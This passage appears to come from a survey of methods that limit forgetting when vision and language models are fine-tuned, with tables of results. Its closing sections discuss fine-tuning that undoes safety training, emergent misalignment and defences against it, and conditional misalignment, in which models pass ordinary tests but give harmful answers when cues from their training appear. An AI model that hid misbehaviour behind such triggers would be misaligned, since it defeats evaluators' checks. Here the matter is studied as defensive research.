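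A theoretical objection comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models on a series of recent visual reasoning tasks, and ordinary RL forgot a great deal. Adding a KL penalty on the current task's data didn't prevent this. They argue that KL has to be small on the old tasks' data, and prove that

loss of average reward on an old task ≤ B √(H · KL_old / 2),

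where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and KL_old the average divergence per token on the old task. With B = 1, H = 100 and KL_old = 0.0002, the old task's score can fall by at most 0.1. KL on new data can replace KL_old only if the two kinds of data are similar.

For small changes in the weights, KL_old is approximately half the squared Fisher-weighted distance from the old weights, if we ignore interactions between weights. Plain drift should therefore predict forgetting well only if the old task is about equally sensitive to all the weights that moved. Fisher-weighted change has an R² of 0.58, so it seems this approximation can also fail, perhaps because real fine-tuning moves the weights too far for it to hold.

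Two other papers make related claims but don't test the predictor. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a simple mixture of old and new behaviour, that an objective like RL's preserves the right share of the old behaviour. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link between KL and forgetting in a proof.

### When staying close can't help

A model that never leaves θ0 keeps its original OOD accuracy, so staying close to θ0 helps only where that accuracy is worth keeping. CLIP is weak on Quickdraw. After unconstrained fine-tuning on paintings, it scored 8.6% on Quickdraw, compared with 6.4% with SPD and 4.3% with L2-SP, although both methods kept the weights closer to θ0. Tian and colleagues conclude that CLIP's pre-training data contained little like Quickdraw. PaliGemma would also have done worse by staying at θ0, since ordinary fine-tuning raised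 its average accuracy on the nine OOD question-answering datasets by 25 points.

By contrast, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that every method that fine-tuned all of CLIP did worse than the original model on the most extreme shifts. The paper also cites an experiment in which CLIP, retrained only on natural images, did about as poorly out of distribution as models trained only on ImageNet. Keeping fine-tuned weights close to that version of CLIP would preserve very little robustness.

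Staying close to the pre-trained weights also can't help when the new task requires the model to change the behaviour that the OOD test depends on. A network that has learned to count every king as 10 will fail a test in which kings count as 13, however little its weights moved. In the card game, LLaMA's OOD accuracy rose until step 140 and then fell, while its ID accuracy kept improving. The weights had to move somewhat, because the model first had to learn the answer format and the arithmetic. A tight limit on that movement could have prevented the early gain as well as the later loss.

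*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast and slow forgetting. Small transformers were trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then on sequences that never used some of its rules. They soon stopped using those rules in their output, but their internal features changed little and they could still apply the rules when the context called for it. They lost that ability only after much longer training, and the paper attributes this slower loss to noisy drift in the weights. Limiting drift might prevent the slow forgetting but is unlikely to prevent the fast forgetting.

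### Changing drift while holding accuracy fixed

Many of the papers that link less drift to better retention compare methods that also differ in other ways. In *RAFT* (2026), the weights moved 12.6% less than in ordinary fine-tuning and the model retained more ability, but the method also changes the training data. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), varied training examples led to better retention than one repeated sentence, but they also moved the weights less, so the results don't show whether the variety or the smaller movement was responsible. Joshi and colleagues found no clear difference in drift between runs with and without catastrophic forgetting.

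A better test would change a trained model's drift while keeping its ID accuracy about the same. WiSE-FT comes close. With α = 0.5, it halved the drift of a large CLIP model without changing the drift's direction. This changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points and raised average accuracy on the shifted datasets by 8.3 points, which is good evidence that drifting less in a given direction can improve robustness.

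In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) made a similar change to language models. LoRA often gives a weight matrix strong new directions that resemble none of the pre-trained ones. When they shrank the strongest new direction in each matrix to 30% of its size, one LLaMA model's forgetting fell by a third and its accuracy on the new task fell by 0.1%. Shrinking a pre-trained direction of similar strength increased forgetting.

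Shuttleworth and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the new directions are especially harmful, but drift alone could also explain it. Shrinking a direction from strength 1 to 0.3 removes 0.7 of drift if the direction came entirely from fine-tuning, but adds 0.7 if it was already in the pre-trained matrix. The experiment therefore supports a link between drift and forgetting at nearly fixed accuracy, but doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of direction.

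However, reducing drift after training doesn't always work. Han and colleagues reversed less than 5% of the forgetting by editing the drifted output embeddings, whereas preventing the same drift during training had avoided far more of it. Presumably the rest of the network had adapted to the changed embeddings.

To separate the effects of distance and direction, researchers could train models with, say, three levels of drift and, at each level, divide the drift differently between early and late layers. They would compare only models with nearly equal ID accuracy. If OOD accuracy fell as drift grew, regardless of which layers moved, total distance would be a useful objective by itself. If OOD accuracy differed as much between models with equal drift as between models with unequal drift, as in the clipart experiment, the choice of layers and directions would matter at least as much as distance.

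*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) used a design that would suit this test, saving a checkpoint every five passes through the data so that models could be compared at equal ID accuracy. It trained image models to copy a pre-trained model's attention patterns, which determine how much each part of an image influences the others. Their attention ended up 97 times closer to the pre-trained model's than fine-tuned models' attention did, but they were less robust than the fine-tuned models when training stopped. Completing the training schedule nearly closed the gap in two of three repeats, and deliberately changing the attention patterns had no detectable effect on robustness. Robustness had taken longer to develop than accuracy, so a test of distance in weights would also have to control for training time.

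## Replacing weight distance with a measure of behaviour

Since drift is an imperfect predictor of lost robustness, some methods limit the change in what the network computes instead of the change in its weights. They keep the task loss as one objective and replace ½‖θ − θ0‖² with one of three measures:

- **Feature distance:** the average of ‖φ(x; θ) − φ(x; θ0)‖², where φ(x; θ) lists the network's internal activations for an input x.
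- **Output divergence:** the average of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)), where π₀ and π are the output probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models. Some methods swap the two.
- **Proxy loss:** the average of −log π(y|x) over inputs x and answers y that stand in for the pre-training data.

Weight drift requires no data and only a few operations per weight. Feature distance and output divergence require inputs, usually the fine-tuning inputs, but no labels. They also require running each batch through the original model. A training step takes roughly as much computation as three such passes, so this adds about a third. The proxy loss doesn't require the original model, but each added example needs an answer and takes as much computation as an ordinary training example.

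Output divergence and the proxy loss are unaffected by weight changes that leave the model's function unchanged. The rescaled ReLU unit described earlier has a drift of 9.04 but an output divergence of zero. Its feature distance can still be nonzero, because the unit's activation becomes ten times as large. θ0 is always Pareto optimal when the second objective is drift, but it may not be under other measures. Under feature distance, linear probing dominates θ0, because training the head lowers the task loss without changing any feature. Under a proxy loss, a step from θ0 may lower both objectives. Output divergence makes little sense with a new, random head, since it would keep the model close to meaningless outputs.

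### Feature distance

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, moved the penalty from weights to features. They first used six existing methods to fine-tune CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ten classification tasks, including car models, textures and satellite images. After each run, they trained linear probes on datasets that the run had not used, and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy compared with probes on the original model.

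They used probes because fine-tuning the image encoder can misalign its features with the text encoder, which lowers zero-shot accuracy even if the features still separate the classes. Probing is therefore a lenient measure, because it misses a loss that would affect users who rely on zero-shot classification.

All six methods caused forgetting, and L2-SP caused the least. Mukhoti and colleagues then replaced its weight distance with feature distance and called the result LDIFS. Matching only the last layer's features didn't work well, so LDIFS joins features from several depths of the network into one vector. It caused less forgetting than L2-SP without losing accuracy on the new task. It also caused less forgetting than five continual-learning methods when models were trained on three tasks in a row.

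This is somewhat surprising, because LDIFS compares features only on the fine-tuning images. A model fine-tuned on satellite images keeps more of its ability to recognise cars, although the penalty is never computed on pictures of cars. Presumably, matching several layers on thousands of images limits how much the shared weights can change.

### "Feed Two Birds": outputs on altered images

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, also changed the inputs on which they compare the two models. They define the distance between two functions as the average of |f(x) − g(x)|² over inputs, and argue that these inputs should be OOD data. Such data are usually unavailable, so they simulate them with RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts to the training images. If x̃ is the altered version of image x, their method, FRR-FT, minimises

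task loss + λ₁ · average of |f_θ(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂ · average of KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x̃)).

The λ₁ term, for alignment, keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs on altered images close to those of the original model. The λ₂ term, for consistency, makes the fine-tuned model give similar outputs for an image and its altered version. If the model gives "lemon" a probability of 90% for a photograph and 60% for the altered copy, with the rest on one other class, this term is 0.23. Each step trains on two versions of every image and runs the original model on one of them, so it takes about 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

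Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned four CLIP models on ImageNet. In cells with two numbers, the first is ImageNet accuracy and the second is average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch.

| CLIP model | Before, OOD only | Ordinary fine-tuning | L2-SP | LDIFS | FRR-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.1 | 76.2 and 41.6 | 64.4 and 42.4 | 76.4 and 41.7 | 76.9 and 46.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 49.8 | 76.2 and 45.4 | 77.6 and 47.5 | 77.3 and 50.1 | 78.8 and 52.2 |
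| ViT-B/16 | 59.4 | 81.3 and 54.6 | 75.5 and 62.4 | 81.4 and 60.4 | 83.3 and 63.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 85.3 and 67.4 | 85.6 and 70.5 | 85.2 and 73.1 | 86.8 and 74.2 |

(The OOD averages come from the individual scores. Three of the published averages for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differ from these by half a point.)

FRR-FT was best on both measures for every model. LDIFS beat L2-SP out of distribution on two of the four models. L2-SP lost almost 12 points of ImageNet accuracy with the ResNet-50 and 6 with ViT-B/16, but gained accuracy with the other two models. Its penalty was therefore probably far too strong for the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. A fair comparison would tune λ for each model.

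All four FRR-FT models have higher OOD averages than the original CLIP, mainly because of ImageNet-V2 and the sketches. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, they scored 1.2 to 3.1 points below the original.

Much of FRR-FT's gain comes from its consistency term, which doesn't involve the pre-trained weights θ0. With ViT-B/32, this term alone raised OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%, more than L2-SP did. Adding it to L2-SP or LDIFS would show how much of FRR-FT's lead comes from its choice of distance and how much from training on altered images.

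Yuan and colleagues also moved CLIP's weights in random directions, keeping the distance equal as measured in weights, features, class scores or "function space". Accuracy fell least when they measured the distance in function space. But a distance of 0.0004 in weights isn't comparable to one of 0.0004 in outputs, and a model whose outputs have hardly changed must have nearly the same accuracy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which distance makes the better penalty.

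On iWildCam, which tests how well models recognise animals at new camera locations, the original ViT-B/32 was only 12.9% accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 60.2%, LDIFS 65.2%, L2-SP 68.9% and FRR-FT 72.5%. Penalising distance from the original model can evidently help even when that model's accuracy is low, perhaps because it limits overfitting. With the larger ViT-L/14, FRR-FT raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.8% but lowered the F1 score, which weights rare and common species equally, from 45.4 to 43.4.

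### EOUPCT: text from the original model

The pre-training data for a language model are usually unavailable, but the model can generate text. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this text to find out which changes would damage general knowledge. Its method, EOUPCT, is for models that learn a series of tasks.

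1. **Generate text.** A soft prompt, a short list of trainable vectors, goes in front of the original model's input. At each position the model produces a weighted average of token embeddings instead of choosing one token, so gradients can flow back to the prompt.
2. **Measure the change.** The loss L_pre is the mean squared difference between the original and current models' representations of this text. Its gradient with respect to the current model's weights, g_pre, serves as the estimate of the pre-training gradient.
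3. **Look for vulnerable knowledge.** EOUPCT takes a trial step on the new task and trains the prompt to produce text on which L_pre is then as large as possible. A further penalty discourages prompts whose g_pre resembles those from earlier tasks.
4. **Remove conflicts.** EOUPCT removes from both g_pre and the task gradient g_new any component along the stored gradients of earlier tasks. If g_new·g_pre is still negative, it also removes the component of g_new along g_pre, using PCGrad's formula. The weights then move against the sum of the two gradients.

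The trial step saves computation because a direct search for text on which the gradients conflict would require second derivatives. Using L_pre after a trial step of size α for the search requires only first derivatives, and this loss is approximately L_pre − α g_new·g_pre. Wang and colleagues call the two searches equivalent, but the L_pre term in this formula also depends on the prompt, so the search can favour text on which the model has already changed. The penalty on similar gradients still requires second derivatives, because it must also be differentiated with respect to the prompt.

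#### How g_pre differs from displacement

DiGraP compares the task gradient with the displacement θ − θ0, which treats all weights alike. For small changes in the weights, g_pre is proportional to JᵀJ(θ − θ0), where J describes how the model's representations of the generated text respond to each weight, so g_pre is the displacement reweighted by its effect on behaviour.

Suppose two weights have each moved by 1, and the representations depend only on the first, with a slope of 3. The displacement is (1, 1), while the gradient of half the squared change in representations is (9, 0). If the task gradient is (1, −2), its dot product with the displacement is −1, so DiGraP detects a conflict. With full projection, it changes the task gradient to (1.5, −1.5). The original task gradient's dot product with (9, 0) is positive, so EOUPCT detects no conflict and leaves it unchanged. The second weight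 can keep moving because it has no effect on the generated text.

Like the displacement, g_pre is zero at θ0, where the two models are identical. It is the gradient of a distance from the original model, and it equals the true pre-training gradient only under further assumptions. Near a well-trained θ0, each gradient is roughly the displacement multiplied by a curvature matrix, so the estimate is reasonable if the generated text exercises the same abilities as the pre-training data.

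Because EOUPCT adds g_pre to the update, every sufficiently small step of plain gradient descent lowers L_pre on the current text whenever g_pre isn't zero. If the second gradient came from displacement instead, learning would almost stop, as it does in full PCGrad. EOUPCT can still learn because a short text constrains only some directions.

That also limits the protection. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on forgetting across all pre-training data, but they assume that the prompt search finds the worst case and that soft prompts can approximate any relevant text. Their sensitivity tests used generated sequences of only 4 to 32 tokens, and lengthening them to 32 brought no further benefit.

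#### Results

EOUPCT was tested on six language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, which were trained on 15 language tasks in three orders, using LoRA with rank 4. General knowledge was measured by the score on nine subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Compared with the best of five earlier methods, EOUPCT raised average accuracy by 3.5% and reduced forgetting by 3.7%. The detailed scores show that these are percentage points, and that "accuracy" includes ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. The average lead was about 2 points for Qwen3-8B and 6 for Gemma2-9B.

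On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, Gemma2-9B lost 0.9 points with EOUPCT, 7.4 with the best earlier method and 11.5 with ordinary LoRA. For Qwen3-4B, the loss on these questions rose from 0.7 to 3.0 points without the projection against g_pre, and to 4.1 without the projection against earlier tasks. The three versions ranked the same way on the other two models in this test. Protecting earlier tasks therefore did at least as much to preserve general knowledge as using the estimated pre-training gradient. The five baselines do not include a plain penalty on L_pre with ordinary generated text, a comparison that would show whether the prompt search and projections are worth their extra computation.

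### Shifting the trade-off curve

Changing λ selects a different compromise for the same starting model and method, whereas a better starting model or method can improve every compromise at once. To measure this, researchers fine-tune with many settings, plot each model's new-task loss against its loss on pre-training data, and keep the front of points that no other point dominates. The ideal front for these losses, taken over all possible weights, doesn't depend on θ0. But fine-tuning reaches only a small part of weight space, and both θ0 and the optimiser affect which part.

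#### Sharpness-aware pre-training

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed θ0. If pre-training ended near a minimum, a fine-tuning change Δ raises the pre-training loss by approximately

½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖² · κ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the pre-training loss and κ is its curvature in the direction of Δ. With a drift of 0.5, the loss rises by 1 if κ is 8 but only by 0.25 if κ is 2. Penalties on drift reduce ‖Δ‖, while a flatter starting point reduces κ.

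Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to find a starting point in a flatter region of the loss. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where nearby weights also work well, but roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Watts and colleagues compared models of 20 to 150 million weights trained with SAM or AdamW before fine-tuning. When a 60-million-weight model was fine-tuned on code to the same new-task loss, its pre-training loss rose by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW, which is 80% less forgetting. The SAM models were often slightly worse before fine-tuning. They also had lower curvature in the fine-tuning direction, and Watts and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to this rather than to smaller fine-tuning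 steps. The quadratic formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially after large fine-tuning steps, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction.

Higher learning rates in pre-training also improved the curve, as did lowering the rate over a shorter final phase. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that forgetting in SmolLM3 jumped when its developers began to lower the rate. Using SAM only in the final phase of pre-training kept much of its benefit with about 10% more computation.

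In a larger test, Watts and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a further 50 billion tokens using either SAM or the standard optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored 42.9 on general benchmarks and the standard version scored 43.2. At the same fine-tuning loss, the SAM version forgot 31% less after training on the MetaMath mathematics data, 22% less on another mathematics set and 35% less on instruction data. Watts and colleagues report no improvement after fine-tuning on music data and don't know why.

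#### Keeping the pre-training optimiser

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, studied the choice of fine-tuning optimiser. They pre-trained GPT-2-small once with AdamW and once with Muon, which makes the singular values of each matrix update nearly equal. They then fine-tuned both models with each optimiser on mathematics, instructions and code, over a range of learning rates. In all six combinations of starting model and task, fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pre-training gave the better curve.

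Their explanation uses feature distance. For a layer whose weights change by ΔW, they approximate forgetting by

½ · average of ‖ΔW x‖²,

where x is the layer's input on pre-training data. Adam tends to produce sparse inputs, with a few large values, and Muon produces denser ones. The inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same length, but adding δ to all four weights of a unit changes its output by δ for the sparse input and 2δ for the dense one. Adam moves weights by similar amounts, so its updates do less damage to a model that Adam has trained. Liu and colleagues prove a general version, but it assumes that optimisers shape activations in exactly this way.

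LoRA gave a worse trade-off between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning with the pre-training optimiser. For every LoRA model based on GPT-2, some fully fine-tuned model had forgotten less and learned at least as much, and the result was similar for Llama-2-7B on mathematics. An earlier study by Dan Biderman and others had found that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Liu and colleagues reproduced that result when they compared the methods only at the learning rates that were best for the new task. Lowering the learning rate also makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, with a better trade-off than LoRA's. Liu and colleagues had no suitable larger model pre-trained with Muon, so the evidence for matching optimisers in both directions comes only from GPT-2.

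#### Proxy data for choosing weights

Proxy data can also determine which weights to train. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with 1.3 billion weights and a memory layer of a million slots. The model reads only a few slots for each input. For each batch, they updated only the 500 slots that the model read often for that batch but rarely for 1,000 batches of general web text.

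Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning. The improvement held across a sweep of settings, so the trade-off curve had shifted. The method needs a model with a memory layer from the start. It used plain gradient descent while the baselines used AdamW, but they report that it still forgot less when all of the methods used AdamW.

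### Retaining safety behaviour

Before releasing a language model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can undo this training, even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. In this setting, θ0 is the model after safety training, and the goal is to retain how it responds to requests that the fine-tuning data may not include.

#### A limit on alignment loss or on parameters

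*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to preserve such behaviour. One limits the loss on a proxy for the original alignment data, and the other limits the distance ‖θ − θ0‖.

For the proxy loss, they prove that the remaining loss of alignment has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/λ and others that depend on how far the proxy's prompts and answers differ from the originals. A larger λ can't remove those other parts. The cost to the new task is at most

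λ · Σ D(x) · KL(μ_proxy(·|x) ‖ μ_task(·|x)),

where D(x) is the frequency of prompt x in the proxy data and the sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. If the two share no prompts, the bound is zero. Conflict arises when the same prompt has one answer in the proxy data and another in the task data. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to learn the right answers to both sets of prompts.

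When the distance from θ0 is limited to a radius r, the alignment loss grows by at most r times its steepness around θ0. The paper's bound on new-task performance needs correcting because it gives an improvement of ‖g‖²/(2S) for any radius, where g is the task gradient at θ0 and S bounds the curvature. The model can't improve at all when r is zero. If r is below ‖g‖/S, the argument guarantees an improvement of only r‖g‖ − ½Sr².

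The experiments began by training Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with GPT-4 answers that served as the alignment data. Alpaca-GPT-4 was a better proxy for this data than Alpaca, which has the same prompts but answers from an older model. New-task performance fell least when the model was fine-tuned on code, as the theory predicts, since code requests overlap little with general instructions. The distance constraint, applied as an L2-SP penalty, could preserve alignment well but left a higher new-task loss than the proxy data did.

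This supports using proxy data when they are available. But Chen and colleagues measured "safety" as the loss on Orca, so their experiments show how well a model retained general instruction-following, not whether it still refused harmful requests.

A gradient method that checks for conflict only at the start of training can also miss conflict that develops later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that safety depends on a small set of directions in weight space, and that the curvature of the new task's loss can steer training into them even if the first gradients don't point that way. For example, if the task loss contains the term θ₁θ₂ and both weights start at zero, the term's gradient with respect to θ₂ is zero. Once θ₁ has moved to 0.5, that gradient is 0.5, so the term now pushes on θ₂. A method therefore has to repeat the check during training, as EOUPCT does.

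#### Defences against emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and others found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested ways for a company that offers fine-tuning to prevent this.

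They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 training examples in each. Another language model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 general questions. They also checked whether each defence blocked learning from the customer's data, including the narrow harmful behaviour itself and two harmless tasks: arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, and questions in Faroese. The misalignment scores below are percentages averaged over the four datasets.

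| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Swapped arithmetic, hardest level | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| Feature distance (LDIFS) | 18.8 | 36.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Output divergence (KL) | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| 5% random benign examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
| 5% selected benign examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 40.3 |

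Every LDIFS score is close to that of the undefended model. The penalty probably had little effect on training at the chosen strength, so this is weak evidence against feature distance in general.

The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but also stopped the model from learning swapped arithmetic. It compares the original and fine-tuned models on the fine-tuning prompts, where this task requires different answers. But the formula doesn't predict complete failure. If both terms are per-token averages and the divergence runs from the original model to the fine-tuned one, the best compromise at λ = 0.1 still gives each correct token a probability of about 91%. The penalty may therefore have been stronger than the published λ suggests, for instance because the two terms were scaled differently.

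Adding benign examples worked better because their prompts differ from the customer's. To select them, Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate by

(loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε),

where ε is a small constant, and chose those with the highest scores. The misaligned models came from subjects other than the one under test. The researchers also filtered out refusals, which had made the model's other answers less coherent. Scoring the candidates is a one-time cost, and the 5% of extra examples adds about 5% to training.

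Adding an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that training need not build it into the weights, reduced misaligned general answers to 0.8%. However, it stopped a smaller model from improving at mathematics through reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised that model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the mildest version of this defence accuracy was 66.0% after training. It was 87.7% with a KL penalty and 91.3% with 5% benign data. Kaczér and colleagues ran most of the other experiments only once, so small differences in the table may be noise.

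A model that scores low for misalignment on general questions may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models can pass ordinary tests after further training on benign data, or after training with a prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, yet give harmful answers when a question contains cues from the original training context. A defended model therefore also needs testing on unrelated questions that imitate the format or subject of its fine-tuning data.
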